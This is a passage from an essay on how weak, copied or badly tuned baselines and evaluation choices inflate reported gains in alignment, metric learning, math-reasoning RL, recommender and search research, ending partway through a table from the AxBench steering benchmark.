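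Even a grid search can miss good settings if its range is too narrow or its steps too coarse, and it covers only the settings the researcher thought of. A method may need shuffled training data, a particular starting point or early stopping. People who know the method may find these details too obvious to write down, and anyone else can easily miss them.

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) re-examines a paper on a neural ranking model for search. That paper reported an average precision of 0.2971 for the model, compared with 0.2865 for query expansion, an older technique that adds related words to the query. Lin reran the simple ranking formula underneath the query expansion and got almost the same score as the paper, so that part of the baseline was well tuned. But when he built query expansion on BM25, another old formula, and tuned the two together, he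 got 0.2973. This eliminated the reported gain, although the neural model kept a small lead on a second measure.

Lin picked this paper as an example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. He suspects the main cause is that researchers put too little effort into tuning baselines, since a better baseline only makes their own result look smaller.

### Borrowed rows in alignment papers

Alignment researchers also copy baselines, and the SimPO paper is a convenient source. Meng and colleagues tuned all their baselines and encourage others to adopt their experimental settings for fairer comparisons.

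Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, took most of their main results table from the SimPO paper. They say so openly and explain that they did it for consistency. Their method, Selective DPO, leaves out preference pairs that are too difficult for the model. It works in three steps:

1. Split the preference pairs in half at random, train a DPO model on each half, and repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six models.
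2. Measure each pair's average loss under the three models that did not train on it. A high loss means that the pair is difficult.
3. Train the final model with DPO on the easier half of the pairs, starting with the easiest.

The table below gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Its DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO scores are identical to those in the SimPO paper.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Source of the score |
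|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% | SimPO paper |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 22.0% | SimPO paper |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% | Gao and colleagues' own runs |

Gao and colleagues report in their abstract that Selective DPO raises win rates by 9–16% compared with DPO. This matches the uncorrected win-rate differences between their own runs and the copied DPO rows, which are 9.8 points for Llama and 16.4 for Mistral. The paper's main claim therefore depends on DPO models that another group trained. With length control, the differences are 6.7 and 12.0 points.

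The borrowed Mistral rows also come from a different starting model. For Llama, Gao and colleagues started from the SFT model that Meng and colleagues had released. For Mistral, they started from mistral-7b-sft-beta, while a GitHub list of the SimPO paper's models gives zephyr-7b-sft-full. Both Mistral models were trained from the same base model on the same conversations, so the effect may be small. But the gain over DPO is almost twice as large for Mistral as for Llama, and the table can't show how much of that comes from the starting model.

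Tuning is less of a problem in this comparison. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO, and the borrowed DPO scores also came from a search. They also tested DPO with label smoothing, a variant that allows for wrong labels. It scored 15.2% on Mistral and 17.7% on Llama, close to the borrowed scores for plain DPO. Gao and colleagues probably trained the label-smoothed models themselves, since the SimPO paper doesn't report any. If so, a rerun of plain DPO might also have scored close to the borrowed numbers.

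A separate experiment gives better evidence for the idea behind the method. Gao and colleagues trained DPO themselves on four models and two datasets, with three seeds each. They used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO on the filtered data too, which if anything favored the baseline. A reward model still scored the models trained on the easier pairs higher in all eight cases. However, Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff after seeing these results, which came from the same 805 prompts as the final AlpacaEval scores.

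In a further comparison on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Gao and colleagues reran the strongest rivals instead of copying their scores. These were SimPO and WPO, a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose answers the current model is likely to write (*WPO*, 2024). They tried three learning rates for each method. Selective DPO had the highest uncorrected win rates, but its length-controlled win rates were only comparable to its rivals'. In the table with borrowed rows, its length-controlled win rate was 5.6 points higher than SimPO's on Mistral and 2.9 points higher on Llama. The lead may be smaller in the reruns because the methods were tuned more evenly, but the change of models could also explain it.

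A copied result may have passed through more than one paper. The GitHub list gives the ORPO model for Mistral as kaist-ai/mistral-orpo-beta, which ORPO's inventors released. But the SimPO paper says that its ORPO runs started from the same SFT models as the other baselines. If the list is right, one group trained the ORPO model, a second group tested it, and Gao and colleagues copied the resulting 14.7% into their table. Readers of that third paper would have no way of knowing that the ORPO model was trained differently from the other baselines.

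A ranking from one set-up may also fail in another. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used unusual preference data, in which the preferred answers came from a small model and the rejected ones from an even smaller one. It reports that SimPO, after a search over eight combinations of settings, scored 1 point lower than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. Someone relying on the SimPO paper's table would have expected SimPO to win. The two results are compatible because the data, starting model and benchmarks were all different.

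The date of a borrowed score also matters. DPO came out in May 2023, but according to Lambert it took until about the fall for people to find the right data and settings. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then showed how well it could work. A DPO score from the summer of 2023 could therefore be accurate but still a weak baseline for a paper written a year later. The same may apply to any new method whose only published scores come from its first few months.

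### When copying is sound

Copying published baseline numbers saves the cost of tuning the baselines, about $17,700 in the earlier estimate. A rerun can also score worse than the published result, especially if the researcher doesn't know the method well. Hong and colleagues' failed DPO run on Llama-2 is an example. Meng and colleagues had help with their KTO and CPO baselines from people who had worked on those methods, but most researchers won't have that help.

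Rendle and colleagues go further and argue against the custom of running as many baselines as possible from scratch for each paper, because one group can't run all of them well. Lin also sees some value in copying. He says language researchers customarily start from the results table of the best earlier paper and add a row for their own model. This makes it harder to leave out a strong competitor, which was the problem in search research.

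These arguments support copying a good score, so it matters who produced the score and why. The inventors of a method want it to do well, and so do competitors in a contest like the Netflix Prize. Their scores are likely to be near the method's best, or a little above it because of lucky runs. A new method that beats such a score in the same set-up has passed a hard test. A score from a paper that introduced a rival method is less trustworthy, because the researchers had no reason to push it higher. The SimPO paper introduced a rival to every baseline in its table, so the value of its baseline scores depends on how carefully Meng and colleagues tuned those baselines.

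When a baseline has several published scores for the same set-up, the best one is the right one to copy. A researcher who copied 0.8256 for matrix factorization instead of 0.803, where lower is better, would have overstated a new method's gain by 0.0226.

The set-up must also match, including the starting model, the data and the version of the judge. Meng and colleagues released many of their baseline models as well as the scores, so researchers can sometimes have these models answer the prompts again and score the answers with a current judge, without any training. That removes differences in judging and decoding, but not in training.

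Rerunning a single baseline is a useful check on the other copied scores, and it takes only one training run and one evaluation. If a researcher's own DPO run scores close to the copied DPO result, the two set-ups are probably similar enough to compare. If it scores five points higher, the other copied scores may be too low as well.

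## Differences in set-up that are credited to the method

Rerunning a baseline avoids the risk of copying a bad score, but the comparison can still mislead if the two runs differ in more than the method. If researchers apply their own method to a stronger starting model than the baseline's, or let that model write longer answers, the reported gain combines the effects of the method and those changes, and a results table shows only the total.

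### The metric learning retest

Metric learning is the training of models to place similar items close together. A typical model turns each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photos of the same bird species get similar numbers and a program can search for look-alikes. Most new methods in this field are new loss functions. Two older ones serve as baselines. The contrastive loss pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they pass fixed distances. The triplet loss takes one item and compares its distance to a similar item with its distance to a dissimilar one:

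loss = max(0, d_similar − d_dissimilar + m)

The margin m sets how much closer the similar item has to be before the loss reaches zero.

Many metric learning papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher accuracy than the triplet loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that these papers had changed much more than the loss.

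The largest difference was in the network. Researchers start from a network already trained to classify ordinary photos, and some of these networks are better than others before any metric learning. On a standard set of bird photos, the nearest match was the right species for 48.7% of photos with ResNet50 and 41.1% with the older GoogleNet. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its method on ResNet50 with competing methods on GoogleNet, which gave its method an initial advantage of about 8 to 10 percentage points on each of the three standard datasets.

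Other differences were harder to see. Longer embeddings raise accuracy, and papers used different lengths. Most papers described a simple crop of the training images, but the published code for some recent ones used a more varied crop that reduces overfitting. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper doesn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on the bird photos.

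The baselines were also badly set up. Many of the low scores for the two old losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, so this code would use 16 of them. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers kept citing the low scores.

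Musgrave and colleagues then retested 14 methods with the same network, embedding size, batch size, cropping and optimizer. For each method, they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. They chose settings without looking at the test data, trained each method 10 times with its best settings and averaged the results. The table shows how often each method's nearest match was correct.

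| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss | Best of the 12 newer methods | Relative gain over contrastive | Relative gain over triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% | −0.6% | 5.4% |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| SOP (products) | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Gains of 100% had shrunk to less than 5%, even though the table lists only the best newer method for each dataset. The remaining gains on cars and products are several times larger than the confidence intervals, so the newer methods had brought some progress. But two of the three best methods, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left face recognition losses out of their experiments.

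Using the same set-up for every method can also be unfair to one that needs a different set-up. FastAP, one of the newer losses, was among the worst in the retest, but it caught up with the others on the bird photos when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. The other results barely changed.

Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, independently compared many loss functions and addressed many of the same flaws. According to Musgrave and colleagues, they tuned each loss with a small grid around the values in the original papers and did not address tuning on test data. Musgrave and colleagues found that a broader search greatly reduced the differences between losses.

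### Choosing settings on the test data

In a sound experiment, researchers compare settings on validation data and use the test data only for the final score. In most of the metric learning papers, researchers used no validation data. They measured accuracy on the test data at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value.

Picking the best of many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) selects partly for luck, as picking the best of many settings does. This luck inflates the reported test score if researchers pick using the test data, but not if they pick using separate validation data.

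For k equally good candidates, the expected inflation is

inflation ≈ c_k × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Here SE is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the candidates' results, and c_k is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.95 for 24 candidates. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives the 2 points mentioned earlier for AlpacaEval 2. It gives 2.8 points for a model that solves 70% of a 500-problem math test, and 11.5 points for a model that solves 30% of a 30-problem test.

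Choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates a new method's score, which produces a spurious gain when the baseline has only a single score. Uneven tuning budgets produce spurious gains in the same way.

The judged benchmarks in alignment research make this mistake easy, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard each consist of one list of prompts with no part reserved for tuning. Gao and colleagues made it when they chose the 50% cutoff for Selective DPO. (Researchers have also tuned recommender systems on test data.)

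In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small math model for 2,000 steps and saved it every 20 steps. They state openly that they reported the checkpoint with the best average on six benchmarks. The reported scores come from those same six benchmarks, and the starting model had no checkpoints to choose from.

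Checkpoint selection can explain only a small part of this result. The reported score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Choosing the best checkpoint for MATH-500 alone, instead of for the average, would have raised the final score only to 74.4%. The starting model's low score is a bigger problem for this study.

### Set-up differences in alignment papers

The **starting checkpoint** can matter more than the method. On AlpacaEval 2, Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B, without any further training, beat every model that Meng and colleagues trained from the base model.

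The **SFT data** also affect the starting point and, for DPO, the reference model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested two models that different groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both groups had used worked solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, but had collected different sets. One model solved 80.8% of MATH-500 and the other 88.3%. A method's performance can also depend on whether there is an SFT stage at all, as Gorbatovski and colleagues found for ORPO.

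Researchers can also replace the **preference pairs** with new ones made from the model's own answers, which reflect its current mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative version of DPO that does this. It beat plain DPO on dialogue, though some of its lead may come from the additional training. If a new method gets fresh pairs while its DPO baseline keeps the old ones, the results table shows the whole difference as the new method's gain.

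Other differences arise after training, when researchers measure the models. The best measurements of their size come from reinforcement learning on math problems, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct. Researchers use PPO and GRPO for this as well, and they often take the untrained starting model as the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed one part of the evaluation at a time and left the models as they were:

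- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing a related setting, top-p, which limits the choice to the likeliest words, moved them by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware produced scores up to 8 points apart.
- Switching between two evaluation programs, which differ in prompt template and in how they extract the final answer from the text, changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's at 26.6%.
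- Lowering the limit on answer length cut some answers off before the model had finished, which reduced accuracy.

Using the same temperature for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because different models perform best at different temperatures. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning decoding settings separately for each model.

### Chance variation on small benchmarks

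Some of these effects are large because the tests are small. AIME 2024, from an American high school competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines how a model samples its answers. They report standard deviations between 5 and 15 points. These runs all used the same trained models, so training with different seeds would add further variation.

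They then remeasured models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each AIME score is the average of ten runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
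| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several math tests. When tested with the same set-up, none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. Open-RS2 led the starting model by 2.6 points, less than the standard error of the difference, which was about 2.9 points even after averaging ten runs.

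DeepScaleR led by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, more than three standard errors, and by almost as much on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only model in this group with robust gains across benchmarks. They judged that FastCuRL's improvement did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, and took this as a sign of overfitting to older benchmarks.

### Starting models that score too low

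An evaluation that underrates a paper's starting model inflates the measured gain by the same amount, unless it also underrates the trained model. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score that the model's developers had published or that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Most of the papers understated the starting score so much that the real improvement was unclear. In several, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's score from a proper evaluation.

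They list ordinary evaluation settings as likely causes, such as the prompt format, the program that extracts answers, the temperature and the limit on answer length. If correcting these settings raises the score as much as training does, the training may have taught the model little more than how to cope with a poor evaluation.

One of the seven papers, by Wang and colleagues, trained models on a single math problem. Another, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information. Rewarding a random half of the answers raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewarding any answer inside a box command, the format that the instructions asked for, raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

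The table sets the scores from both papers against the starting scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. All figures are for MATH-500.

| Starting model and training | Start, as reported | After training | Start, remeasured | Reported gain | Gain over remeasured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
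| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, format rewards | 49.4% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example | 36.0% | 73.6% | 51.7% | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, one example | 71.0% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 9.0 | −4.9 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper by Shao and colleagues, gives a rougher estimate of the same kind. It puts the remaining gains at about 15 points for correct rewards, 5 for random rewards and none for format rewards.

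The last column compares scores from two different set-ups, so it could understate the gains, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. This problem is serious for the last row, where Wang and colleagues let the model write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768. With the higher limit, the trained model might well have scored above 84.9%.

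The evidence that the corrected gain is about right is better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues used one set-up to measure the starting model and three models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 64.3% and the trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain of 12 to 15 points. That agrees well with the 14.2 points in the first row. Alibaba's own chat version of the model scored 82.9%, higher than all three.

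### How much a prompt can change the baseline

Shao and colleagues tested how much the starting score depends on the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same 500 problems with each of five prompts, without further training.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| Short label identifying a math problem | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
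| SimpleRL-Zoo, from another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, worked better as a prompt than any of the sensible prompts. Most random text would presumably not do this, since Shao and colleagues note that random prompts don't always help. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding a sentence telling the model to use Python raised its score by 15.0 points.

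This makes it harder to say which starting score is correct. Shao and colleagues made a defensible choice in using the default prompt from the model's developers, but their score was still 19 points below what the same model could reach. Format explains only part of the difference, because the prompt that produced the most readable answers got only the third-highest score.

The team responded to doubts about the baseline by saying that its findings hold across several prompts. Models trained with the default prompt, the short label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt all ended up with similar scores, which supports the claim that training improves the model under each of these prompts. But the starting scores range from 49.4% to 63.2%, so the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a final score of 78.5%, the gain would be about 29 points for the default prompt and 15 for the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

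Wang and colleagues ran similar checks on their own result. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 65.0% when they rewarded only the answer format, on a larger set of problems, and to 73.6% when they trained it on correct answers to one problem. The abstract of their paper's final version includes this correction and puts the improvement beyond format at 8.6 points, less than a quarter of the full 37.6.

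Putting a single worked example into the prompt, without any training, raised the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the same example brought it to 79.2%, so the prompt alone achieved most of the gain. A prompted starting model takes almost no effort to test and would have been a far stronger baseline.

Better answer extraction alone would not have closed the gap. Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the text, boxed or not. This method scored the small starting model at 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the usual program, so the uncredited answers were wrong or missing. One reason may be that about 40% of this model's responses ended in repetition, which can keep it from reaching a final answer.

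When Wang and colleagues saved the small model through their training software before any training, its score rose from 36.0% to 39.6% because the software stored the weights at higher precision. They used the lower figure as the starting score because the re-saved model's results varied somewhat. This choice adds as much as 3.6 points to the reported gain.

### Whether the gain depends on the starting model

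A gain that remains after correction may still be specific to one family of models. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards helped Qwen models but usually either had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Many papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning had tested their methods only or mainly on Qwen. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods, including the one-example training, on other models, most of the gains disappeared.

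Shao and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that training can strengthen habits a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. It got 60.9% of the problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. In their February 2026 revision, they trace this to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favor answers the model already tends to give. They also warn in the new abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect better capabilities.

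*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, lists two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The second explanation is that strong models improve under almost any training. Some researchers have seen such gains outside the Qwen family and argue that GRPO's update limit has too small an effect to matter. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, models and update limits, so the review treats the question as open. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also links conflicting results in this field to how well the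 starting model already suits the task.

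## Simple methods left out of the comparison

Wang and colleagues found that putting one worked example in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced most of the improvement that came from training the model on that example. But many researchers never compare a new method with the simplest alternative. Their results tables can mislead readers even if every method listed is well tuned and tested in the same set-up, because a simpler method that would have scored higher is missing.

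### Twelve neural recommenders retested

The most thorough evidence comes from recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, searched six conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed a neural network for top-n recommendation, the task of picking the few items a user is most likely to want. They found 26 papers, and could get working code and at least one of the datasets for 12. They wrote to the researchers behind the other 14 and got no reply in 10 cases.

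Each of the 12 methods was rerun on its original data and measures and compared with a fixed set of older methods. The simplest of these are nearest-neighbor methods, which date from the 1990s. ItemKNN, for example, treats two items as similar if largely the same people chose both, and recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. The set also included matrix factorization and two linear models, SLIM (2011) and EASE (2019).

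The linear models predict a user's interest in an item by adding up weights for the other items that the user has chosen. Let X be a table of users and items, with a 1 wherever a user chose an item. EASE finds the weights B that minimize

‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

while the diagonal of B stays at zero, so that no item predicts itself. The solution takes a single matrix inversion. With P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, the weight of item i in predicting item j is −P_ij / P_jj. The penalty λ is the only setting to tune.

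Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 50 settings for each older method on each dataset. For the neural methods they kept the published settings, with one exception, because the inventors had chosen those settings for the same data. Simple methods such as nearest neighbors beat 8 of the 12 neural methods. When the comparison also included linear models and matrix factorization, only 1 of the 12 clearly beat the older methods, and only on one dataset. The study fitted 41,000 models, using 253 days of computing time.

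The study's design somewhat favors the older methods. It ran a fresh search for good settings for them but not for the neural methods. It also counted a neural method as beaten if any of about ten older methods did better, which gave the older methods more chances to win by luck. Some of the beaten methods still won on individual datasets. On a set of Amazon film ratings, a neural network called DMF put the right film in its top ten for 78.2% of users, compared with 73.5% for the best older method. The study is therefore strong evidence that the published comparisons didn't support the claimed gains, but weaker evidence that the older methods are better.

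### NeuMF and Mult-VAE

NeuMF, published in 2017, became a baseline for most later neural recommenders. Matrix factorization combines a user's numbers with an item's by a fixed formula, while NeuMF uses a neural network that learns how to combine them. The original test withheld the last item each user had chosen, mixed it with 100 random items and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten. The table gives the share of users whose withheld item ranked in the top ten in the retest.

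| Method | MovieLens 1M | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 45.3% | 27.4% |
| ItemKNN | 66.3% | 87.7% |
| Matrix factorization (iALS) | 71.1% | 87.6% |
| SLIM | 71.6% | 86.8% |
| EASE | 71.9% | 86.8% |
| NeuMF | 70.9% | 87.8% |

NeuMF was close to the best older method on both datasets but not clearly ahead on either. On Pinterest, ItemKNN trailed NeuMF by 0.1 points on this measure but beat it on nDCG, which also accounts for how high the right item ranks.

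The original paper reported that NeuMF beat every baseline, including ItemKNN. But NeuMF's inventors had tuned only ItemKNN's number of neighbors. The retest also tuned its similarity measure, its data weighting and how far it discounts similarities based on few shared users. A simple method can therefore appear in a results table and still be effectively left out of the comparison. After the retest's first results came out, NeuMF's inventors supplied a new configuration, which scored slightly better but didn't change the conclusion.

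Leaving out a simple method can distort a series of papers. A 2015 network called CDL recommended scientific articles, and a 2017 network called CVAE improved on it. On one dataset, CDL's top 50 suggestions contained 5.8% of the articles that users had saved, and CVAE's contained 8.1%. A nearest-neighbor method that compared only the content of the articles found 19.9%, but neither paper had compared its network with this method.

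The exception among the 12 was Mult-VAE, a 2018 network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it with likely additions. On MovieLens 20M, it beat every method available at the time on all six measures. Its nDCG for the top 100 items was 0.416, compared with 0.402 for SLIM, the next best. On Netflix data, SLIM had the higher nDCG, but Mult-VAE found a larger share of the relevant items. A year later, the much simpler EASE outperformed Mult-VAE on most measures.

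The Mult-VAE paper had already compared its method with SLIM, a strong simple method. But including SLIM did not guarantee that a paper's reported gains would hold up. The paper on another network, NeuRec, also included SLIM but didn't describe how SLIM was tuned, and in the retest older methods beat NeuRec on almost every measure.

On a dataset from the review site Epinions, simply recommending the most popular items to everyone worked far better than any of the older personalized methods. A network called CMN also did well, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues attribute to its preference for popular items. Without the popularity baseline, CMN's score would have looked like evidence of good personal recommendations.

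### The missing baselines were the cheap ones

An alignment paper might plausibly leave out PPO because training with it takes a lot of compute, but the methods neglected in recommender research usually needed less compute than the new ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues timed one training run of each of several methods on the same machine. Nearly all the neural methods used its GPU, while the older ones used only its CPU.

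| Dataset | Neural method | Time | Older method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | NeuMF | 4 hours | SLIM | 4 minutes |
| Pinterest | NeuMF | over 2 days | SLIM | 12 minutes |
| MovieLens 1M | DMF | almost 5 days | iALS | 4 minutes |
| CiteULike-a (articles) | CDL | almost 2 hours | Nearest neighbors with content | under 10 seconds |
| MovieLens 20M | Mult-VAE | 21 minutes | SLIM | almost 2 hours |

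EASE needed only about 12 seconds on MovieLens 1M and was more accurate than NeuMF. It wasn't available in 2017, when "Neural Collaborative Filtering" introduced NeuMF, but the paper could have included SLIM. Trying 50 settings of SLIM at 4 minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is less than one training run of NeuMF. For the article recommender, trying 50 settings of the nearest-neighbor method would have taken about eight minutes. Computing time can't explain why researchers left such methods out or barely tuned them.

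Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues nevertheless consider computing time part of the problem. They suggest that tuning takes so much of it that researchers are tempted to reuse settings from earlier papers, even when those papers used different data. This fits the neural baselines, since tuning NeuMF over 50 settings would take more than eight days for MovieLens 1M alone. Computing time may therefore explain why the slow baselines were badly tuned, but it doesn't explain why the fast ones were left out.

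The study gives several possible reasons why researchers leave out simple methods. Reviewers may object to a paper that doesn't use neural networks, so researchers look for rivals among other neural networks. Authors often copy the design of an earlier experiment along with its list of baselines. Some good methods are hardly known. For example, two simple graph-based recommenders appeared at leading conferences and did very well in the retest, but few researchers cite them. Confirmation bias may also play a part. The study can't separate these causes. All of them would affect alignment research too, however much compute became available.

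The Mult-VAE paper included SLIM as a baseline even though SLIM took longer to train, and Mult-VAE's gain was the only one that partly held up.

### Recommenders since 2021

The 2021 study and an earlier version from 2019 drew a lot of attention, but the same problems have turned up in newer work. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) retested four recommenders from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences. All four adapt diffusion, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to remove noise step by step. The researchers compared them with 18 older models, trying up to 50 settings for each. In all four cases, at least one older model did as well or better.

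The results for DiffRec, the first of the four, show how a poor choice of simple baseline can mislead readers. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings, the top ten suggestions from DiffRec's best variant contained 8.4% of the relevant books, compared with 11.3% for ItemKNN. The original paper had included one traditional method, a form of matrix factorization called MF-BPR. In the retest, MF-BPR found only 4.4%, less than any other baseline in the main results except recommending the most popular books. A reader of the original table would have concluded that traditional methods were far behind, because the only one included does badly on this dataset.

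Benigni and colleagues also doubt that diffusion suits the task. A diffusion model can produce many plausible versions of a user's history, but the usual tests reward one nearly fixed list. They found that the four models restrict this ability so heavily that little remains.

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, studied networks designed to infer why a user is browsing, for instance to compare products or to find a gift. They could run the code from five of 13 recent papers in leading journals and conferences. Each of the five networks performed worse than at least one tuned traditional model.

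KGIN took almost 33 hours to train on a fashion dataset, while ItemKNN took 141 seconds. ItemKNN's top 20 recommendations included 12.2% of the relevant items, compared with 10.2% for KGIN in the rerun and 11.4% in KGIN's original paper. BIGCF's original table had fifteen baselines, many with scores identical to those in an earlier paper. In the retest, every older personalized method beat BIGCF on all the datasets where the older method could run. A long list of baselines does little to prevent overstated gains if most of them are recent networks with the same weaknesses.

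Several of the five papers also fixed the embedding size, the number of values that describe each user and item, at the same small number for every method. These papers described this as fair, but it can hold back methods that need more values. Benigni and colleagues point to research by others showing that matrix factorization can need thousands, while the common choice is 64 or 128.

Jannach and Ferrari Dacrema worked on all three of these retests, so the studies aren't fully independent. Other groups have reached similar conclusions, and some have found exceptions. Shehzad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Anelli and colleagues in which some graph neural networks beat well-tuned traditional methods on certain datasets.

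### Real progress in document search

Search research went through a similar dispute with a different outcome. Lin's essay on the "neural hype" and a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues both reported that recent neural ranking methods were no better at a standard retrieval task than older non-neural methods. Lin then published what he called a recantation. According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, he acknowledged that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, had brought progress on some document retrieval tasks, but he still found that papers commonly compared neural rankers only with weak baselines.

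Weak baselines therefore make it hard to tell which of a field's many reported gains are real, but the field can still produce a much better method. Neural networks were helping with search within about a year of the early comparisons, which could have been read as evidence that they never would. Alignment research could also produce such a method.

### Steering language models with and without autoencoders

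Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has a similar case involving language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers hoped to steer models with these features. For example, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature while the model writes should make it mention the bridge.

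Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark to compare this with simpler ways of getting the same result. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. An LLM judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

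score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so an answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a 0 in any category scores 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, half the instructions served to choose the strength and the other half to measure the score.

| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
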